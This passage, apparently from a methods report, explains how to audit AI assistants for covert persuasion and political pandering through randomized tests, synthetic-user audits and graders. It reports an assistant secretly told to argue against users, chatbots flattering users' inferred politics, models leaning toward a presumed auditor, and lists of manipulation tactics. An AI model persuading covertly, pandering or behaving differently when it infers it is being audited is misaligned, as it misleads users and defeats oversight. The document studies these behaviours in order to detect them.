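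Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the arms. In the 2012 Facebook experiment, the raw difference in turnout was 0.17 points (95% interval: −0.05 to 0.40). After Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, it was 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). The interval narrowed by only about a tenth, so the result became significant mainly because the estimate rose. An analyst who can choose among adjustments after seeing the results could easily find one that raises the estimate enough to make it significant, which is a good reason to fix the choice in advance.

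The variables must also be measured before assignment. Someone's answer in the third week of a test may already reflect the slant, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

With an exposure rate of 5%, an effect of 0.068 SD on exposed users and an $R^2$ of 0.8, a test that uses both earlier answers and ghost answers needs about 13,600 users per arm instead of 1.4 million. Only about 680 of them have to take the final survey, but all of them have to take the first, because nobody knows at that point who will ask about rents.

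### What the eight-week test could have detected

A standard error of 0.018 SD implies a minimum detectable effect of

$$2.8 \times 0.018 \approx 0.05 \text{ SD}$$

for a two-sided test with 80% power. The estimate of 0.034 SD was well below this. Velez and colleagues used a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold of 1.645 SEs. If the true effect is exactly 0.034 SD, it lies $0.034/0.018 = 1.89$ SEs from zero, or 0.24 SEs beyond that threshold, and the power is about 60%. Four in ten repetitions of the experiment would find nothing significant.

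Raising the power to 80% on a two-sided test would take about 5,600 respondents. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters to get 2,566 respondents, so at the same rate they would have needed to invite 10.9 million. Only 12.1 million voters in the three states had a usable email address on file.

When a weak test does find a significant effect, it also tends to overestimate it. With this standard error, an estimate has to reach 0.030 SD to be significant on the one-sided test. If the true effect were only 0.01 SD, about 14% of tests would still be significant, and their estimates would average 0.039 SD, nearly four times the true effect. Lewis and Rao make the same point about advertising, and mention that the statisticians Gelman and Carlin named this the "exaggeration factor." This is another reason to treat 0.034 SD as uncertain. If operators published only their significant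 results, outsiders would overestimate how much assistants persuade, even if every published test were sound.

### Repeated looks, many outcomes and clusters

All these numbers assume that investigators analyze one outcome once. An operator with a live dashboard is likely to check more often. If a variant has no effect, and the operator tests the data five times as they come in and stops at the first result with $p < 0.05$, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%. To avoid this, the operator can either choose a single analysis date in advance or set a stricter threshold for every look. With five equally spaced looks, requiring $p < 0.016$ each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

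Testing many opinions has a similar effect. If a variant affects none of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 0.05 threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of outcomes, which nearly doubles the required sample when there are 20. Velez and colleagues used Holm's method, a slightly less strict correction, on nine questions about how users saw the assistant. Users had a stronger sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and the correction raised the p-value for that increase from about 0.005 to 0.049.

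An operator that screens hundreds of topics after every update may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the topics it flags. If it sets this rate at 5% and flags 20 topics, it should expect about one false alarm. It can then retest all 20 on new users.

Randomizing groups of people raises the number again, because people in the same group resemble one another. If each group has $m$ members and a share $\rho$ of the variation in attitudes lies between groups, the sample has to grow by a factor of

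$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Randomizing two-person households with $\rho = 0.5$ multiplies the required sample by 1.5. Randomizing towns with 1,000 users each multiplies it by about 11, even with a $\rho$ of just 0.01. Detecting 0.034 SD would then take 150,000 people per arm instead of 13,600.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

An operator that tests an update and finds no significant effect can't conclude from this alone that the update persuades no one, because a small enough test is likely to miss a real effect. An *equivalence test* requires the operator to show that any effect is too small to matter. Before the test, the investigators choose the largest effect, in either direction, that they would consider negligible. Afterwards they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger positive effect and one to rule out a larger negative effect. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval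 for the effect lies entirely within these bounds.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used the method in an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot, either with or without a prominent label identifying it as AI. The researchers had decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to matter. The label changed the chatbot's effect on opinion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because that whole interval was within the ±3.7-point bounds, they could conclude that the label made no meaningful difference, whereas an ordinary test would only have failed to find one.

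Whether an effect counts as negligible depends on the bound. Their bound of 0.15 SD was reasonable for a chatbot that moved people by more than 12 points. For covert persuasion, the same bound would treat an effect four times as large as the eight-week estimate as negligible. The 90% interval in the eight-week experiment runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD, so the effect would count as negligible with a bound of 0.07 SD but not with one of 0.05 SD. Velez and colleagues had not set a bound beforehand.

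If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with a bound of $b$ needs about $17.1/b^2$ people per arm for 80% power. Ruling out effects of 0.034 SD or more therefore takes about 14,800 people per arm, slightly more than it takes to detect an effect of that size. An operator would need about 4.3 million per arm to rule out a shift of a tenth of a percentage point. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but a regulator could reasonably specify a bound and ask for a test large enough to rule out effects beyond it.

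### Many users, few answers

The company behind a popular assistant could assign 4 million people to each arm in an afternoon, but it would then have to find out what they believe. Bond and colleagues avoided this problem because states publish records of who voted, whereas there is no public record of people's opinions on issues such as rent control.

Even simple ratings of an assistant's work take time to collect. The tests of a software-writing agent in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* ran for two to three weeks each and collected at least 150 user ratings per condition. With 150 independent ratings per condition, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.32 SD. The researchers got more significant results by adding ratings that a model had predicted for other conversations. This method could work for opinions only if people's messages showed what they had come to believe,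 and someone who asks why rents are high may never say what they think of the answer.

A synthetic audit can generate more conversations, but a survey depends on people's willingness to answer. In Facebook's long-running test of removing ads, about 3% of invited users completed the survey. At that rate, an operator that needed 1.4 million answers per arm would have to invite about 45 million people in each. If it used ghost answers to identify whom to survey, it would need the logs of about 2.3 million users per arm and would invite only the 113,000 who were flagged.

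Nonresponse can also create a false effect larger than the real one. Suppose half of all users support rent control, and half of the users in each arm would normally answer the survey. The slanted version annoys some supporters, so that 49% of them answer instead of 50%. Supporters then make up

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.50} = 49.5\%$$

of that arm's respondents. The survey shows a drop of half a percentage point in support although nobody has changed their mind. That is five times the tenth of a point that a very large test might be looking for, and the overall response rates would differ by only half a point. When few people answer, the problem gets worse. If the response rate among supporters falls from 3.0% to 2.9%, the false drop is more than 0.8 points.

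In the eight-week experiment, 81.2% to 81.3% of each group answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups. This is reassuring for a study that paid its participants, but with about 3,000 people, the difference in response rates between groups is uncertain by two or three percentage points either way. A check like this can't rule out a bias of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

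Earlier answers also help investigators correct for people who drop out. If they know who supported rent control before the test, they can see that supporters are missing from one arm and adjust for it. But some people may stop answering because the assistant changed their minds, and investigators can't use earlier answers to tell them apart from people whose views stayed the same. Adding more users would then narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

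## Building synthetic users to question a deployed assistant

A sock-puppet audit avoids the problem of survey response because it measures what the assistant writes rather than what people believe. Auditors also write the synthetic users, which gives them far more control than in a randomized test. But if they are careless about how a synthetic user talks, they can mistake the effect of that choice for a property of the assistant.

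### The parts of an audit

Suppose outside auditors suspect that an operator has added the line about rent control. Their synthetic users first need a way to reach the assistant. The easiest is an *API*, which lets programs send messages to a model without opening the app. However, an API may lack features that ordinary users have. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy risks from the memory of commercial AI agents, used the companies' web pages because their APIs had no long-term memory. The researchers logged in to each synthetic account by hand, and a program then opened chats, submitted prompts and recorded the replies. On the companion app Replika, the program had to type one character at a time because the page rejected text inserted all at once.

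Web pages are also slow to work with. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) limited its queries to chatbot pages to 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the services, which allows at most 1,200 a day if the program runs nonstop.

The assistant can learn about the user from the account itself. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that used two weeks of real people's conversations with a model. A condensed user profile in the model's memory increased agreeableness more than anything else tested, while mirroring of users' political beliefs increased only when models could infer those beliefs accurately. An audit that uses empty accounts could therefore miss pandering that develops over weeks of use.

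Each synthetic user also needs a persona, for example a renter in Sacramento who supports rent control and writes short, impatient messages. The assistant should not see the persona. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on tasks such as travel planning and financial advice. Its simulated users follow private persona cards, and the assistant learns about the users only from their messages.

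The opening message should be the same for every persona unless the auditors mean to vary it. For most of their tasks, Deng, Li and colleagues also save the assistant's first reply and reuse it, so that every persona continues from the same exchange. Auditors comparing two variants of an assistant can keep only the opening message the same, since the first reply is part of what they are comparing.

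After the opening, one rule determines what the user writes next and another determines when the conversation ends. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) ends a conversation at a termination signal or after six turns. Letting satisfied users leave can distort a comparison, because an assistant that satisfies them quickly has fewer turns to introduce a slanted argument. It helps to record why each conversation stopped.

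Auditors repeat each conversation many times because a model can answer the same message differently. They should log every message with the date, the access route and the model version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the behavior of the same API endpoint reversed completely between tests two months apart.

### Scripts and language-model users

With a fixed script, every user of a given type sends the same words whatever the assistant replies. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used scripts to test models from six companies, three through their APIs and three on his own machines. Each user reveals a view through small talk, asks a question about the topic, presses twice for a direct answer and finally asks the model to guess the user's ideology. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.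 Counting a version of each topic in which the user reveals nothing, there were 25 combinations of topic and user. With 50 conversations for each combination and model, that makes

$$25 \times 6 \times 50 = 7{,}500 \text{ conversations}$$

Because the scripts differ only in the view the user reveals, any systematic difference between the answers comes from that view. But as *KnowSim* (2026) points out, scripted users cannot react. If the assistant asks which city the user lives in, the script moves to its next line without answering, so a long conversation soon stops resembling a real one.

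A language model in the role of the user can answer that question, but the assistant then influences what the user writes next, sometimes by a surprising amount. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers long instructions for booking trips, with options to try in a fixed order, and changed only the style of the assistant's replies. One simulated user followed its instructions correctly in 62.8% of 500 cases when replies named just the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when they repeated the details of the attempt, which it used to keep track of what it had tried. In one case, with the less detailed replies, it gave up on a taxi after trying three of five car models. With the more detailed replies, it went on to the fourth, which was available.

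Requiring the simulated user to keep a written record of its attempts raised its success rate to between 90.6% and 96.0% for every reply style. The same requirement lowered the success rate of the smallest model tested from 25.2% to 16.8%.

An update that makes an assistant repeat more of what users write could also help a synthetic user stick to its argument. Conversations before and after the update would then differ both because the assistant behaves differently and because the synthetic user responds to that behavior. Comparing whole conversations still measures the combined effect of the update on this kind of synthetic user. Comparing only the tenth replies would be misleading, because by then the two versions of the assistant are answering different messages.

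Auditors can get some of the benefits of both methods by letting a language model converse freely and then ending each conversation with the same fixed questions. They can also send the user's messages from a conversation with the old variant unchanged to the new one, although some may no longer make sense.

### Changing the signal without changing the behavior

Morosini and colleagues define precisely what a matched audit should estimate. They call the rule that governs a synthetic user's actions its *behavior policy*, written $\pi$. In their experiment this is the persona prompt. The *signal* $S$ is what the platform can observe or infer about the user, such as a stated age. The outcome $Y$ summarizes what the account receives, for example the share of toxic posts in its feed. The quantity of interest, or *estimand*, is how far the expected outcome moves when the signal changes from $s_0$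 to $s_1$ while the policy stays fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi, S = s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi, S = s_0]$$

Many audits instead compare users who differ in both respects:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi_1, S = s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi_0, S = s_0]$$

In a hypothetical audit, an assistant's memory describes one user as a tenant and another as a landlord. Auditors score its answers to both users from −10 (entirely against rent control) to +10 (entirely in favor).

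| Question | Tenant in memory | Landlord in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Why are rents so high? | +1 | −1 |
| Would a rent cap hurt small landlords? | −2 | −4 |

If the tenant asks the first question and the landlord asks the second, the scores differ by 5 points. The memory accounts for 2 of those points (the difference across either row), and the question accounts for the other 3 (the difference down either column). Auditors who ran only those two conversations could not separate the two effects, and might report that the assistant treats landlords and tenants very differently.

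Paired prompts drawn from real data can also differ in more than the trait being tested. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in "Standard" American English. Other researchers had used these pairs to test models for bias against the dialect. But the crowdworkers had also been told to fix punctuation and remove emoticons, and many took out swear words without being asked. Harvey and colleagues found that the original contained more common swear words than the rewrite in over 10% of pairs. Models tend to give toxic replies to toxic prompts, so a worse reply to the original might have nothing to do with dialect.

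### What 1,120 accounts received on X

Morosini and colleagues estimated these differences on X over the 24 days starting on Election Day 2024. They divided the 80 accounts for each of their 14 personas into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's profile, and each of the others had a different location, age or gender. Every day, each account had four ten-minute sessions on the algorithmic "For You" feed and four on the chronological "Following" feed. The accounts saw posts more than 200,000 times in total, and GPT-4o decided how each account responded to them.

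Averaged over all the personas, changing the profile made little difference. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived a correction for multiple testing. But the changes seemed to have opposite effects on different personas. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six outcomes. The researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

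The two feeds differed much more. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The extra right-leaning posts went to both groups in similar proportions, as expected from a common push. The drop in left-leaning posts was significant only for right-leaning personas, which looks more like pandering. The signal does not vary in this comparison, since every account used both feeds. The comparison is also more exposed to GPT-4o's quirks, because the model's choices about what to like and follow helped determine what the algorithm recommended.

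X selected from posts that other people had written and had no access to the persona prompts. Its only information about an account came from the profile, the IP address (which hints at a location) and actions such as likes and follows, so the researchers could change a birth date or an IP address without changing the account's behavior. With a chatbot, the messages are both the user's behavior and most of the evidence about who the user is. Auditors can still change the user's apparent identity without changing the question by putting the identity signal elsewhere, for instance in the assistant's memory or in a separate description of the user.

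In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with synthetic users. Each model commented on short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy question. The researchers varied whether the prompt described the user as a particular type of conservative, centrist or liberal and, separately, whether the user gave an opinion. On a 20-point scale from left to right, Kimi K2.5's answers were 15.8 points further right for users described as right-leaning than for those described as left-leaning. When users gave an opinion without a description, its answers moved away from their view, with a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed more by opinion than by description, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points.

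When the prompt included both a description of the user and an opinion, the answers also shifted by much less than the sum of the separate shifts. When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5's answers moved 6.9 points to the right. An audit that gave each persona a description and matching opinions would miss both results. However, the experiment used single questions, so it does not show whether a longer conversation would eventually outweigh the description.

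### Arguing with ChatGPT and Grok

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT-4o and Grok using synthetic users that reacted to the chatbots' replies. The conversations took place in January and February 2026 and covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The five personas were a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times with the same instructions. The personas argued for their positions but never stated their ideology, so the chatbot had to infer it.

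The synthetic users ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 through DeepSeek's API. The paper's supplement does not specify how their messages reached ChatGPT-4o and Grok, so the results may not apply to the consumer apps, which can have their own system prompts and memory.

*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. The synthetic users judged agreement themselves. They had instructions to debate the chatbot, try to change its position, and end the conversation with one codeword if they succeeded or another if they concluded that they never would.

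These instructions make the agreement rate hard to apply to ordinary use. Someone who wants to know whether noncitizens vote may ask once and leave, whereas the synthetic users kept arguing until they won, gave up or reached the turn limit. Timoneda cites a study in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. A chatbot may also concede a point because the argument for it is good. Some of the personas' positions are reasonable and compatible. One is that people have a right to question official medical claims, and another is that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without changing its position.

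All the personas were instructed to argue, so that instruction alone can't explain the differences between them. But a persona's tone may affect how readily it says the chatbot agrees. Averaged over the five personas, 87% of conversations with sympathetic users ended in agreement, compared with 82% for curious users and 67% for confrontational ones. Yet the researchers describe pandering as strongest with confrontational personas. Confrontational users may simply be slower to acknowledge that the chatbot has changed its position. The distinction between sympathetic and curious tones is also doubtful, because GPT-4o labeled 70% of the sympathetic opening messages as curious when asked to identify their tone.

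Bisbee and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic users had drifted toward the chatbot's position, which could make the chatbot look more agreeable than it was. They had GPT-4o rate the conversations, and in most combinations of persona, tone and topic it rated users as holding their original position more than 85% of the time. Confrontational users almost never wavered. The curious centrist discussing elections abandoned the original position most often, in 11% of conversations.

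The best evidence of pandering comes from fixed questions that the researchers asked after the arguments. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" about 60 to 70% of the time after talking with the right-wing populist, and more than 85% of the time after talking with a centrist or liberal. Grok did so about 65% of the time after talking with the populist and 75% after talking with the liberals. The wording was identical for every persona, so these differences must come from the earlier conversations. The persona made almost no difference to either chatbot's answer on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

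ChatGPT also treated the personas differently on subjects that nobody was arguing about. The progressive persona received 39% of its health-food restaurant recommendations, compared with the 20% expected if the chatbot had ignored politics. To see whether something similar happens with real people, the researchers examined 7,674 political conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Whether users wrote "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", the chatbot tended to use the same term in reply. This evidence is observational, but these users had not been instructed to win an argument.

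### Separating pandering from a common push

An audit can separate pandering from a common push the same way a randomized test does, using the slant of the answers instead of changes in users' ratings. The common push is the average of the slant scores for answers given to a supporter and an opponent of rent control. Pandering is half the difference between the two scores, with the opponent's subtracted from the supporter's.

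The following invented scores again run from −10 (entirely against rent control) to +10 (entirely in favor).

| Assistant | Supporter | Neutral user | Opponent | Common push | Pandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panders | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Argues against rent control to everyone | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Does both | +1 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 4 |
| Panders, and takes the neutral user for an opponent | +4 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

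An audit with only the neutral user would score the first two assistants 0 and the other three −3. It would pass an assistant that tells users on each side what they want to hear. It would also report the last assistant as biased against rent control, although that assistant favors whichever side it thinks the user is on. More repetitions would make these scores more precise but would not correct either error.

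The last row is a realistic possibility. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On a smaller set of questions, the models were asked what the unidentified asker wanted to hear, and they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When they described this asker in their own words, they usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic.

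The midpoints of the ranges are about 29% for the Republican and 89% for the Democrat, which average 59%. That is much closer to an even split than the 74% for the unidentified asker, which suggests that most of the apparent lean came from the models' inferences about who was asking. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the two descriptions are equally strong cues, and because the Democratic figure is capped at 100% and so has little room to rise.

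Opposing personas should express their views with similar strength. If the opponent of rent control argues forcefully and the supporter is lukewarm, an assistant that only panders might score −4 with the opponent and +2 with the supporter. The average of −1 would look like a push against rent control that is common to both conversations. It also helps to include milder and stronger versions of each persona.

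Both patterns can occur together. When Bisbee and colleagues asked for news sources, Grok matched its recommendations to the user's politics, but it also suggested conservative outlets such as Fox News to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did. An assistant can also do the opposite of pandering. The covert assistant in Velez and colleagues' field experiment would have had a negative pandering score because it was instructed to argue against each user's view.

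Refusals need their own category, because an assistant that declines to take sides can get the same score as one that gives a balanced answer. Timoneda found that Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion with nearly all users. Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. GPT-5.5 answered and mirrored users on both sides. All six models accommodated users on pineapple pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of pandering.

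None of these scores shows whether a fair answer on rent control would score zero. Auditors who want to know what an update changed can avoid that question by running the same personas on both versions and subtracting the scores. Timoneda did this with Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. The older version accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. He reports that the average position stayed flat, so an audit that tracked only the average would have missed the change.

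## Scoring the answers and choosing the number of conversations

The rent-control scores used so far, from −10 to +10, depend on someone being able to read an answer and give it a number. Auditors should decide how to score answers before collecting transcripts, because a reader who already suspects the operator can find a slant in almost anything. They also have to decide what a fair answer would look like and how many conversations to run.

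### From transcript to score

Mirrored requests are the easiest to score. Auditors ask for an essay defending rent control and another attacking it, and a grader judges whether the assistant argued both sides equally well. Anthropic calls this method "Paired Prompts" and uses it to assess political bias in its Claude models. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, follows Anthropic's rubric. A grader rates each pair of answers for even-handedness and each answer for refusal and hedging. Subtracting the "pro" answer's refusal or hedging score from the "con" answer's gives a gap, which is positive if the assistant refused or hedged more when arguing against something.

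A mirrored pair shows only how the assistant responds to a user who wants one side argued. The rent-control line might not change either essay but still tilt the answer to "Why are rents so high?", so an audit also needs open questions. A grader can score the answers to these questions for *stance*, the position that an answer as a whole favors.

A stance score can miss a slant created by leaving things out, which auditors can detect with *omission coding*. They list in advance the considerations that a well-informed person might raise, such as security for existing tenants or less new construction, and the grader marks which ones appear in each answer. Every answer omits something, so a single omission is weak evidence of a slant. But if security for tenants appears in 60 of 100 answers from the old version and in 15 of 100 from the new one, the update probably made the system less likely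 to mention it.

The assistant can also mention both considerations but present one more confidently than the other. For example, it might state flatly that rent control reduces construction but say that "some advocates believe" it protects tenants. To catch this, the grader records how confident the assistant sounds about each factual claim, and the auditors compare that confidence with the strength of the evidence.

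Recommended sources are easy to count, and they can reveal a slant that is hard to see in carefully worded answers. In Velez and colleagues' social media pilot, the hidden instruction steered web searches toward favorable evidence, so even an accurate summary of the search results would have been one-sided.

Finally, a grader can look for named manipulative tactics. In their studies of manipulation at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight:

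- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of 15 tactics, including false authority and encouraging dependence, and scores each from 0 to 10 over a whole dialogue. A polite, accurate but one-sided answer about rents contains none of DeepMind's eight tactics, so counting tactics would miss the rent-control line.

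### Human and model graders

A language model can grade far more transcripts than people can, but people should grade a sample to check it. The plain percentage of cases in which two graders agree is a poor check when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose two graders each flag 3.4% of conversations at random. They will still agree on 93.4% of them, mostly because neither flagged anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

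$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The two random graders would get a kappa of about 0, and graders who always agree would get 1. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of graders.

Graders agree more about concrete features than about abstract ones. Chen and colleagues compared a human grader with a model grader in their benchmark of persuasive models. The weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.94 for calls to action and 0.90 for named sources and numbers, but only 0.58 for appeals to morals and values. The two graders had sometimes interpreted the instructions differently. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral, but only 0.65 on which way it leaned, just below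 the study's minimum of 0.67. The researchers also calibrated their model grader on one set of answers and tested it on another. Testing it on the answers used for calibration would have made it look better than it was.

A grader that often misjudges single answers can still be useful for averages. When Fu and colleagues had three volunteers rate the political lean of 100 answers, their average rating correlated at 0.63 with the average of three model judges, so the two shared only about 39% of their variation. Random errors mostly cancel over hundreds of answers, but a grader's own slant does not. If a grader scores every answer 2 points too far to the left, the error disappears when auditors subtract the old version's average from the new version's, but it remains in any claim that the assistant leans left.

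Human graders make mistakes too, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants recorded which considerations each conversation contained and agreed with one another 72.9% of the time, while a model agreed with them 79.0% of the time. The paper shows how this could happen if each person is right 84% of the time, the model is right 93% of the time, and their errors are independent:

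$$\text{two people: } 0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

$$\text{model and person: } 0.93 \times 0.84 + 0.07 \times 0.16 \approx 0.79$$

Two graders can also agree because they share a blind spot. One precaution is to use graders from different companies and read the cases where they disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes such a check, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed although one of them, while neutral and helpful in tone, did not do what the user had asked. Graders should not know which version of the assistant wrote the answer.

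### Choosing a reference point

A grader can count three arguments against rent control and one in favor and still not know whether the answer is unfair, because the evidence may be lopsided too. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

Mirrored requests test whether an assistant treats both sides equally. Auditors can apply this standard without knowing anything about the topic, but for the same reason an assistant could pass by making equally good cases for and against vaccination. A related standard is that people on both sides should approve of the answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) applies it to 1,600 model responses, using 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 participants. The default answers of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals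 than from conservatives, although the lean varied by issue. But raters can't object when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard, so a well-written but slanted answer might win approval from both sides.

Expert consensus is a better standard for questions of fact, such as whether many noncitizens vote, than for disputes about values. Voting advice falls in between, since experts can say where the parties stand but not which issues should matter to a voter.

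Such an audit can be simple. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes a test in Denmark in February and March 2026. Researchers gave several chatbots the views of fictitious voters and asked which party each voter should choose. They built the voters from answers that real candidates had given to a newspaper-style questionnaire. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

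The candidates' own parties are a natural benchmark here, because a voter with a Venstre candidate's opinions should often be a good match for Venstre. The benchmark is rough, since candidates from politically similar parties can give nearly identical answers. The test also cannot distinguish bias from gaps in a chatbot's information. The researchers point out that most of the chatbots were trained mainly on English-language sources, so nobody knows how accurate they are on Danish politics.

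Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real voters and a more explicit benchmark. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 Germans on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each person cared about each issue, and asked which party the person should have supported in 2025. They then calculated a recommendation from experts' ratings of the parties:

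$$\text{match with party } j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the party's position according to the experts, and $w_i$ is the issue's importance to the voter. The best match is the party with the score closest to zero.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these people. That is 9 or 10 percentage points more than the formula's share (about 20%) and 14 more than the share who reported having voted for the party (about 15%). The formula is the fairer comparison because it uses the same three issues given to Gemini, whereas people choose parties for many other reasons. Even so, the excess may not be favoritism. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration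 than the experts do.

The choice of questions can also change which way a model appears to lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) places the same models left of center when they respond to statements from the Swiss voting-advice site Smartvote, but near the center when they answer questions from Swiss referendums. The meaning of a lean also depends on which position is treated as neutral. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the answers of six chatbots tended toward the positions of Sweden's Social Democrats. The party is on the left, but it is also the country's largest, so the chatbots could equally be leaning toward the mainstream.

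Using the assistant's previous version as the reference avoids these disputes, but it cannot reveal a slant that both versions share. It also requires outsiders to have saved answers before the change, since they usually cannot question the old version afterward.

### Comparing chatbots with human deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx) compares how an assistant changes people's opinions with how a deliberative poll changes them, instead of judging the assistant's text. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* argues that this is a legitimate way for people to change their minds, whichever direction they move, so it counts in an assistant's favor if its conversations move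 opinion in similar directions.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recruited 4,088 people to chat with one of six models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 groups of proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the average change in the original poll.

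The changes were positively associated, both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for proposals on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The control group, who had talked about travel, showed no significant association, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and the contrast is weaker than it seems. The six models hardly differed in their effects on opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

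Disagreement fell after deliberation but not after the chatbot conversations. On the political proposals, the standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and rose by 0.11 after the chats. The rise was significant on its own but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

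They also raise objections to their own standard. A deliberative poll has some bias because somebody has to choose the briefing materials and experts. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant might also inform people better than a poll did, and the benchmark would then penalize it for differing from the poll.

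The averages also make covert persuasion harder to detect. If an assistant moved opinion the wrong way on one proposal out of 65, the overall association would barely change. The covert assistant in the eight-week field test would probably escape notice too, because it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. It would also bring their opinions closer together, as deliberation does. The experiment included no deliberately slanted model, so nobody knows how large a slant must be for the benchmark to detect it.

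### Whether more manipulation means more influence

The public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the number of manipulative tactics a model uses does not predict how many people change their minds, so counting tactics probably can't replace a survey, even if it is cheaper. The model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to, but it was not significantly more persuasive.

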